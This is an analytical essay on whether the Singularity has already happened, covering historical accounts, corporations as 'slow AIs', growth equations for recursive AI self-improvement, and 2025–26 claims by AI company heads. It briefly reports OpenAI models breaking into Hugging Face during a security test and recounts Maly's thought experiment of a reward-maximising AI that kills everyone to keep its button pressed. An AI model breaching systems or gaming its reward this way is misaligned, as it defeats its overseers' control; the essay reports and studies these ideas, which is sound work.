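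Bisson also starts about 500 years ago, with printing and the European discovery of the Americas, but he thinks the Singularity is over. In his account, the curve of change steepened slowly until the 1850s and "shot straight up" around 1900. His evidence is his mother's life in western Kentucky. When she was a child, the nearest city was thirty miles away, an overnight trip by steamboat. People went once a year, when they sold the tobacco crop. After an uncle bought a Ford, the trip took an hour, and Bisson notes that it still does. She later flew to his wedding in New York in three hours, and shortly before she died she took a telephone call from Thailand.

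Much of this happened after 1918, so Bisson agrees with Shalizi that the Singularity is over but not about when it ended. His claim that the curve has since flattened rests partly on the idea that later inventions only refine earlier ones. The Saturn V rocket, he writes, was in the Wright Flyer, and the internet was in the telephone and the television. But one can say this about almost any invention. The telephone refined the telegraph, and the Ford refined the steam carriage, so the same reasoning would imply that little changed around 1900 either. The hour's drive is better evidence that the curve has flattened, but only for transport.

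The economic historian Brad DeLong looks instead at how people work and what they consume. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he argues that before 1800 an economy changed little over a century, and that historians needed to look at perhaps 500 years to see a change. In the richest places today, few people farm, weave or dig, and those who do mostly control machines. Many others teach, nurse or entertain one another. He divides the transformation into two stages, with new possibilities opening up between 1750 and 1870 and lasting patterns forming between 1870 and 2010. In a new introduction when he reposted the text, he called the narrower period from 1776 to 1914 "the real singularity in human history".

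DeLong's version is the easiest to check, because governments record what people do for a living. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 21% in 1930 and 2% in 2000. About half of that fall came after 1930, so on this measure 1914 is too early an end date for the United States and far too early for the world as a whole. DeLong calls the transformation half-made. He noted in 2013 that only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and he expected the rest of the transformation to take much of this century and the next. He thinks the decisive break is over, but that most of the world has yet to experience its effects.

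### Corporations as artificial minds

Shalizi denies that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent. Two other writers treat the corporation as an artificial intelligence that already exists.

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (Maly, 2013) argues that the Singularity has already happened and that the machines it produced, corporations, are still running. The writer Tim Maly starts with a thought experiment about an AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have something else press the button very fast. Maly thinks firms built to maximize profit are already like this. In his account, the best way to make money was for a long time to sell people better goods, so profit and human welfare rose together, but firms then became powerful enough to reshape the planet to suit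 themselves. Maly says he put these thoughts together hastily and that they need about a million caveats.

The other writer is the novelist Charles Stross, who gave the keynote *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He rules out the Singularity, which he considers a religion in disguise, but says that artificial intelligence arrived between 1553 and 1844 in the form of corporations, which he calls "very old, very slow" AIs. In 1844 the British government let anyone register a company for a fee, whereas founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The law treats a company as a person. It can outlive all its members, but it must bring in money to stay in business. Boing Boing (2017) reports that the writer Ted Chiang also regards corporations as "slow AIs".

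Stross rejects the word "Singularity", but he says the future keeps getting harder to predict. When he set a novel ten years ahead, he used to assume that 90% of its world already existed, that he could predict another 9%, and that nobody could foresee the last 1%. By 2017 he had changed these figures to 80%, 15% and 5%. They are a novelist's impressions, but if they are right, unpredictability was still growing a century after Shalizi's end date.

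Corporations can do things no individual can, such as building an airliner, but this does not make them artificial minds, because their employees still do most of the thinking. Stross says corporations relied entirely on people for their internal operation for their first century and a half, and have only recently begun to automate it. Shalizi's description therefore seems more accurate. Maly and Stross have a good example of a powerful system whose goal conflicts with human welfare, but such a system can be dangerous without being intelligent.

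### AI as one more stage

In March 2025 Shalizi returned to markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article for *Science* written with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. The four argue that people should stop thinking of large AI models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered.

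A market price sums up what matters to buyers, so they don't need to know about a failed harvest or a strike at a mine. A language model sums up an enormous body of text in a similar way, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in that text.

Shalizi (2025) put the point more bluntly the following month in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He calls language models a new form of information retrieval and says that worrying about them growing into uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In a note, he complains that people who understand basic mathematics slide from "this function increases" to "this function goes to infinity in finite time", confusing exponential growth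 with hyperbolic growth.

If a language model is a kind of library, a better model gives people better access to what others have written, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to design its own successor. This argument works only as long as the comparison holds. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle do what human minds do, such as building new models of the world and setting new goals. They say that large models cannot do this and that more data and computing power will not change that. The second claim is a prediction, and a model that set and pursued its own research goals would count against it.

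Their article argues for continuity without calling anything a Singularity. In August 2025 Farrell wrote that the approach "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", and *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reproduces the passage. Soon afterwards he returned to the word in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). There he quotes Shalizi's old post, drops its claim that the Singularity was over by 1918, and says that we live in a "Slow Singularity" whose successive stages are mechanized factories, electricity, computers and AI. He calls it slow because each stage requires people to reorganize society and fight over who benefits. In later work with Farrell, Shalizi also treats AI as another stage of a long industrial revolution.

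The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for continuity, but they don't place a Singularity in the past. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and computers, which took decades to change how people worked. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system itself, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Farrell repeats their example of air traffic control, much of which still runs on technology from the middle of the last century because reorganizing it is difficult.

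In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan calls AI "normal" but accepts that it may redefine almost all work, as he says the industrial revolution did. He and Kapoor say that their framework may eventually need revision, but that any such revision lies beyond the horizon of what anyone can usefully anticipate. Kurzweil used a similar image when he explained the Singularity as an event horizon. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe an ordinary limit on foresight, which moves forward with time, and they do not expect a runaway to cause it.

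Critics doubt that the comparison with past technologies still works. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that wouldn't make it wrong. A stronger objection is that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and the industrial revolution doesn't show where they would go if machines took over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of them to supervise AI, which assumes that people will still be better at this than machines.

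| Version | When it began | Over or continuing | Uses the word "Singularity" for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Renaissance | Continuing | Yes |
| Bisson | About 500 years ago | Over | Yes |
| Shalizi in 2010 | Nineteenth century | Over by the end of 1918 | Yes |
| DeLong | About 1750 | Break over, effects still spreading | Yes |
| Maly | No date | Continuing | Yes |
| Stross | Between 1553 and 1844 | Continuing | No, he rejects it |
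| Farrell and colleagues | No single date | Continuing | No |
| Farrell alone | Over two centuries ago | Continuing | Yes, a "Slow Singularity" |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single date | Continuing | No |

### Whether the word still fits

Critics object that all of these versions stretch the definition until it no longer means much. The New Atlantis, commenting on Shalizi's post, says that a Singularity that can happen without our noticing, or that people can still debate, is not the one its believers hope for. A reader added that Vinge saw superhumanity as the essence of the idea.

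Shalizi could reply that people did notice the changes of the nineteenth century but had other names for them. He could also point out that von Neumann's definition, which does not require thinking machines, is older than Vinge's. But von Neumann and Ulam knew about railways, telegraphs and the First World War, and they still thought the Singularity was to come.

A second complaint is that the checks mostly measure upheaval, which other revolutions also caused. Farming changed humanity's ecology, mentality and social organization at least as deeply as industry did. Early farming states also had officials who kept records and tried to bring more people under their control. Farming would fail the check about space and time but would pass enough of the others to make the industrial revolution look less special.

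Bisson's version would tighten the upheaval test by requiring the change to happen within one lifetime, so that an old person no longer recognizes the world of their childhood. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so probably few early farmers experienced such a change. In rich countries, the years from about 1880 to 1960 still pass this much harder test. But that moves the Singularity well past 1918, and it still involves no superhuman intelligence.

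The most important objection for the feedback test is that markets and bureaucracies rely on human minds but do not redesign them. Farrell and colleagues make much the same point when they say that social technologies are possible only because individual people can learn, invent and set goals. In Good's argument, by contrast, the machine improves the intelligence that does the designing.

Shalizi recounts that in January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students and gave each of them a card with one part of the program on it. They proved the theorems by following the cards and, like de Prony's hairdressers, did not need to understand the whole task. An organization can therefore carry out the same procedure as a computer program, and it may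 not matter whether people or machines perform the steps.

Whether a feedback loop runs on people or computers affects its speed. Suppose a state uses its clerks to run schools, and the schools train more clerks, who run more schools. This feedback loop helped to create modern bureaucracies. But a child still needs about ten years of schooling however many clerks there are, so the number of clerks can grow enormously without any generation taking less time to train than the last. Faster computers can run the same program in less time.

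World output grew faster in the boom after the Second World War than before or since. That is a problem for Land, because a runaway that began in the Renaissance should still be accelerating. It is also awkward for Shalizi, whose Singularity ended decades before the fastest growth. Bisson's version fits better because it includes a later flattening. Farrell's "Slow Singularity" is also compatible with the slowdown, but only because it does not require acceleration, which makes it hard to distinguish from two centuries of ordinary economic growth.

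Defenders of the view that the Singularity has already happened also reply that upheaval is the only testable prediction anyone made about it. If superhuman minds are by definition beyond our understanding, no historian can write down in advance what their arrival would look like. The only test left is whether life changed beyond recognition, as it did in the nineteenth century.

This is a fair answer to writers who say only that the future will be unimaginable. It is less fair to Good and Vinge, who both gave dates and described measurable changes. People can compare a machine's work with that of the best engineers and time how long each new generation of machines takes to design, and nothing in the nineteenth century passes either test.

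## 2007 to 2024, what crossing the self-improvement threshold would require

Critics of the claim that the Singularity is underway usually reply that tools which help people improve tools are not a system that improves itself at a rising pace. Compilers, circuit-design programs and chatbots that write code all help people improve tools, as did everything in Engelbart's laboratory. The objection is sound, but critics often treat three separate demands as one: that improvement happen without human involvement, that each round come faster than the last, and that improvement have no upper bound.

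### People, pace and limits

The feedback test doesn't require unlimited improvement. A lump of uranium above the critical size explodes even though its fuel is finite. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion also accept that there are limits. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

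It is harder to say whether people must stop taking part in the process. Suppose machines need 50 weeks to design their successor, and a committee then takes two weeks to approve it. If each generation works twice as fast as the last, successive rounds take 52 weeks, then 27, 14.5, about 8 and about 5, so the rounds get much shorter even with people involved in every one. Once the machines' own work has shrunk to about two weeks, the committee's review keeps the rounds from getting much shorter.

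The feedback test requires only that people not set the pace, and for the first few rounds this committee doesn't. A critic therefore needs to show that the human part takes up a large share of the time, not just that people still approve the work.

The test must require rounds of improvement to come faster and faster, but the rounds must also bring gains of the same size. Chalmers describes a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, but the system ends up only about 21% better than it started. It is therefore safer to time doublings than product releases or generations.

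### Yudkowsky's three schools

The requirement that the pace rise comes from one idea of the Singularity. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted discussions of it into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
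| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets could | Nobody can predict anything after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Good, Yudkowsky |

He thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that superhuman minds would be impossible to predict, and the other that progress would no longer follow the old trend once they existed.

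Present-day evidence for one school can count against another. Altman's "one smooth curve" fits accelerating change well. But if machines had begun to drive their own improvement at a rising pace, the curve should have bent upward even on a logarithmic scale.

The strong claim about an intelligence explosion also gives a number to look for, the ratio of improvements in one round to those in the round before, with the threshold at 100%. Suppose the first round has 100 improvements. If each later round has 99% as many as the one before, the process yields about 10,000 improvements in all and then dies out. If each has 101% as many, the process never dies out by itself. After 20 rounds, the two cases have about 82 and 122 improvements per round, so it would be hard to tell from messy data which side of the threshold a process is on. After 500 rounds, the first has fewer than one per round and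 the second has over 14,000.

### The threshold as an equation

Economists who study research use a simple equation that makes the condition exact. Let A be the capability of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant λ (lambda) measures the return to effort. Doubling the effort, R, multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The constant β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so doubling the capability, A, divides the growth rate by 2^β. If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays the same while A rises, and growth slows.

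If AI supplies all the effort, and software twice as capable does twice as much research, then R equals A and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
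| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 12 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 12 | 78 |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. With λ at 1, growth is exponential. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

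The λ = 0.7 case shows why the three requirements need to be considered separately. No person does any of the research and capability has no upper bound, but the system fails the feedback test because each doubling takes longer than the last. A fully automated laboratory would therefore not prove that a runaway had begun.

The equation leaves a great deal out, including the computer chips that research needs and any change in λ and β. It also makes the large assumption that software twice as capable does twice the research. Most direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research date from 2026. The equation is still useful because it reduces most arguments for and against a runaway to disagreements about a few quantities.

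### Two centuries of automation without a runaway

Machines have been taking over work since the industrial revolution, but American growth did not accelerate for most of the twentieth century. In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, automation alone would have made it accelerate. Long-run growth in that model equals g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technical progress and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1% a year and machines go from doing a third of tasks to two-thirds, growth doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

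*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains how automation and steady growth can go together. It treats tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital with only one nurse cannot make up for the shortage by doing more scans. Output then depends mainly on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

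In a made-up economy, a hundred workers do a hundred essential tasks, one worker to each. Machines then automate half the tasks and can do as much of them as needed, so the workers move to the remaining fifty, two to each. Output doubles, because those fifty tasks were limiting it. Later, machines automate half of the remaining tasks, which leaves four workers on each of 25 tasks, and output doubles again. If these waves come at equal intervals, growth is steady. After ten waves, machines do 99.9% of the tasks, but the economy grows no faster than it did during the first wave.

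What machines make becomes cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with food. Sectors that improve slowly then take up more and more of the economy, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967 as a "cost disease". In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost everything, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are scarce.

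As its authors acknowledge, this explanation requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If the machines also get better, as when the tractor replaced the plough and the combine harvester followed, growth will generally not stay steady. The authors come closer to recent American figures by alternating thirty-year spells of automation with spells in which no new task is automated. So the model shows that two centuries of automation need not produce runaway growth, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have. A rising share of automated work, which companies like to report, is therefore by itself weak evidence about the threshold.

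The same reasoning applies when machines take over research. A single burst of automation raises output but usually does not change long-run growth. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, growth is permanently higher but still steady, because the same scientists concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

If machines take over the last of the research tasks, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, provided that φ (phi) is above zero. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. The condition on φ matches the one above, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1 − φ.

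They also find a case in which an explosion happens while people are still doing a good part of the work. It needs tasks that can partly stand in for one another, so that more machine work makes up for a lack of human work. The condition is

σ/(1 − α) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

where α and b are the shares of production and of research that machines do, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly new ideas raise output. If α, b and φ are all one half, growth explodes whenever σ is above one half, although people still do half the tasks in both factories and laboratories.

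Whether an intelligence explosion requires removing people from the loop depends on whether machine work can make up for slow human work. If it can, an explosion can start with people still involved; otherwise, people have to leave the loop entirely, or at least stop being scarce. Critics and believers who argue about whether humans are "still in the loop" are therefore often disagreeing about substitution without saying so. Aghion and colleagues think complements are the natural case to study, mainly because easy substitution would have produced explosive growth from ordinary investment, without any AI. This seems a good reason for the economy as a whole, but it is less decisive for a single activity such as writing software.

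### What a bottleneck costs

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up, like the human share of computer design in the 1960s. If machines learn to do 90 days of a 100-day research project instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so automating 90% of the work speeds it up at most tenfold. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes this argument about algorithms in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and credits it to Aghion and colleagues. He counts the parts of an algorithm, but the arithmetic works only if each part takes equal time, and one slow part in ten could easily take half the total time.

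| Share of the time that machines take over | Speed-up if machines are ten times faster | Speed-up if machines are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

A tenfold increase in research effort would still be extraordinary, but the faster growth would not last. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, raising effort tenfold and holding it there makes growth about 16 times faster at first. After four doublings of capability, ideas are so much harder to find that growth is back at its old rate. An observer during the first two or three doublings might well think a runaway had begun.

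Removing more bottlenecks raises the limit on speedup. Going from 90% automation to 99% raises it from ten times to a hundred, and 99.9% raises it to a thousand. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but a process can slow down for a while and still be above the threshold. His argument is stronger when he lists bottlenecks that would be hard for machines to remove quickly, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power.

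One technology can improve enormously without speeding up economic growth. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016 and find that calculation became more than 100 billion times faster. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period, and power stations improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits their efficiency.

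Much of the later argument concerns computing power, or "compute", because AI researchers test their ideas by training models on scarce chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents limited compute as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. The equation above shows why. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and effective research effort is compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). Even if AI supplies all the labour, effort grows only as A^(1/3), and the condition for runaway growth becomes λ/3 > β. The comfortable λ of 1.2 then has an effective value of only 0.4, and each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last.

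*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a rough estimate of this sort from laboratory data. Correcting for compute cuts the return to research about threefold, to below the threshold. The two-thirds share is uncertain, and the paper proposes reducing that uncertainty with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more hopeful about software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. A weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two wider loops, in which AI also improves chip design and then chip production. Those loops would remove the limit of a fixed stock of chips, but they would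 run more slowly because factories have to be built.

### Chalmers's argument and its weakest premise

Chalmers gave the most careful version of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

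1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

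He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+ because most methods of making an AI can be extended. Programmers improve almost every program after its first version, and researchers who reach human-level AI through machine learning can run the learning longer or improve it. Copying a human brain in software is an exception, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent.

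The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. Chalmers calls this his most crucial assumption and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In his reply to the 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on it.

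Even if the thesis holds, it covers only the size of the gains, not their pace. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations. If each generation takes two years, that is almost a century. If the first takes two years and each later one runs twice as fast as the one before, all 49 take less than four years. But the last designers would then have to run hundreds of trillions of times as fast as the first, and physical limits would surely stop the speedup before that point. Chalmers distinguishes an "intelligence explosion" from a "speed explosion" and says that either could happen without the other. An intelligence explosion in his sense that took a century, with no speedup, would pass the capability test but fail the feedback test.

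Chalmers also makes the feedback test easier to pass. Because some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restates the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. He notes that the process need not, in principle, begin at the human level. This allows for runaway improvement in a program that is useless at law or medicine. He calls it a substantive open question whether better programming would also improve science or any other ability.

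He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He counters by suggesting that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance.

### The doubts of Walsh, Chiang and Thorstad

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the Australian AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway growth would occur. His criterion is easier to meet than the feedback test because he asks whether machine intelligence will grow exponentially, which doesn't require each doubling to take less time than the last.

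His most interesting objection is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had greatly improved speech and image recognition by 2016. But a program that recognizes speech better is no better at inventing learning methods, and human researchers had made every improvement to deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn.

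This is close to what Yudkowsky said about Engelbart's tools, and it is right about a speech recognizer. But it is much less convincing when the task is AI research, because a program that gets better at writing training software, generating training data and designing experiments is getting better at the work that produces its successor. Eth and Davidson observe that by early 2025 AI companies were already using AI to write code and generate training data, though the systems struggled with longer and less well-defined work.

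Walsh also points out that a faster-thinking dog still wouldn't play chess, so speed does not amount to intelligence. Chalmers, who had partly anticipated this, agrees that they differ but thinks a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the same effects as a large gain in intelligence. A team of competent researchers who did a year's work in a week would change their field without any of them being a genius. But they would still have to wait for their experiments to run, so the compute bottleneck would still apply.

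Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a system in which each generation improves by only half as much as the one before. Such a system can improve infinitely many times without ever exceeding double its original intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but the halving is an assumption, which Walsh supports by observing that most AI systems improved easily at first and then got stuck. That was a fair description of many individual systems, though researchers had often made further progress by replacing the stuck method, as they did when deep learning replaced older methods.

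Ted Chiang thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In his 2021 essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement happens to civilization as a whole and not to individuals. No one person could have built a modern computer from nothing, and each generation inherits tools and knowledge from a very large number of people.

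*Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, mostly accepts this but suggests that there may be more than one way to cross the threshold. The best answer to Chiang is probably that a machine need not be an individual in the relevant sense. Anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a program, and the copies can divide up work and use everything people have published. Chiang's point would still count against a lone machine that rewrites itself, but much less against a company whose researchers are mostly software. Such a company would still buy its chips and electricity from the rest of civilization.

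Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs very fast growth to continue across several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect this. As a warning, he cites world population, which did not stay on von Foerster's curve. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level.

He replies that the Turing example comes from a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when discoveries were easiest, and that it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they designed no computer. His success also suggests that his design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

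Thorstad presents evidence that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but this took so many more people and so much more money that research productivity fell eighteenfold.

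The chip figures are less helpful to him than they look. If growth stayed constant while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so λ in the equation was roughly five times β. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent a runaway if better chips had done research in proportion to their power. They didn't, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the research done.

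So much depends on another of Thorstad's reasons, that intelligence grows far more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability followed this pattern, it would rise by the same amount each time the underlying capacity doubled. Growth would then eventually slow for any β above zero, no matter how large λ was.

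However, the significance of a linear gain depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Equal gains in rating therefore multiply the odds by equal factors, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by odds. Walsh notes more generally that exponential growth on one scale is linear on another. Thorstad could answer that believers should then name the right scale, and he does ask them to. For the feedback test, the natural scale is the time the machines take to produce the next improvement of a given size.

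Thorstad also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". These correspond roughly to R^λ and A^β in the equation. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom gives several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as the quick improvements that engineers could make to the first software copy of a brain. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but replies that one would expect easy early gains from any new technology, including those that later level off. Yudkowsky, in his own longer treatment, which he calls "intelligence explosion microeconomics", still treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence in itself as an open problem.

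### Too early, or never

These disputes produce two reasons for saying that the Singularity has not begun. Walsh, Chiang and Thorstad doubt that machines will cross the threshold at all. Yudkowsky and Chalmers take a future explosion seriously, but their arguments put it after machines outdo the best human minds, or at least can reliably improve on their own designers. On their view, declaring the Singularity because chatbots help programmers would be premature.

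The two groups would also react differently to a system that ran the whole cycle of AI research, with doublings that kept getting shorter. Believers would have the evidence they had been waiting for, but it might not change Thorstad's mind much. He says sceptics can accept that proportionality has held at some point in the history of AI, and need only deny that it will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement. In the table's λ = 1.2 column, the first four doublings take a little over three years and make the software sixteen times as capable. Thorstad could accept all four and still expect the fifth to take longer.

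## 2025 and 2026, company heads say the Singularity has begun

Most writers who argued about the threshold put a runaway in the future or doubted that it would come. In June 2025 Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Over the next thirteen months Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made similar claims, and Altman repeated his.

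### Four announcements

Altman's essay describes what it is like to live through the Singularity, where "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", but doesn't define the term. As evidence, he says that AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways and that scientists report being two or three times more productive. He expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027.

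Musk did define the Singularity. In January 2026 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he meant an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". His evidence was that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially. That doesn't support his definition, because steady exponential growth has no point of no return.

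By the end of the month Musk was claiming less. Fortune (2026) reports that he called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "Just the very early stages of the singularity". He added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, a standard by which all of history so far is early. Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. Missed forecasts are a reason not to take his word about the present, though they don't refute his claim.

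On 19 May 2026 Hassabis closed his part of Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that to him the word means "the era that we're in". He felt that this year was the beginning because AI agents and coding tools were starting to work and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. If the Singularity is just the present era, we are in it by definition, but "foothills" suggests that the main event is still ahead. In a talk hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said people would realize in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills, a prediction that nobody can check before 2036.

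Altman made his second announcement on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is the moment." ABC News took him to mean that AI had reached the threshold of improving itself, but he does not say that in his widely quoted remarks. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* reports that he described a gradual move into the Singularity, and that a year earlier he had predicted AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030. He therefore seems to think the Singularity can begin some years before machines pass the capability test.

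Musk soon agreed, writing that "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The word "many" weakens his claim, since calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which quotes the post, defines the Singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That definition is so broad that the circuit-design programs of the 1960s arguably met it. Axios also says the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw computing infrastructure.

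### Altman's essay as an argument

*The Gentle Singularity* is the only one of these announcements that offers much of an argument. Altman argues that AI already makes scientists more productive, including AI researchers, and so speeds up the creation of better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and admits that it differs from a system rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) likewise understood him to mean researchers using AI. Altman also argues that the change will be enormous but feel manageable, because people quickly get used to each advance.

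The evidence for the first step is hearsay. Altman writes that "we already hear from scientists" about their productivity, without saying which scientists or how they measured it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and others have since tried to measure the effect directly.

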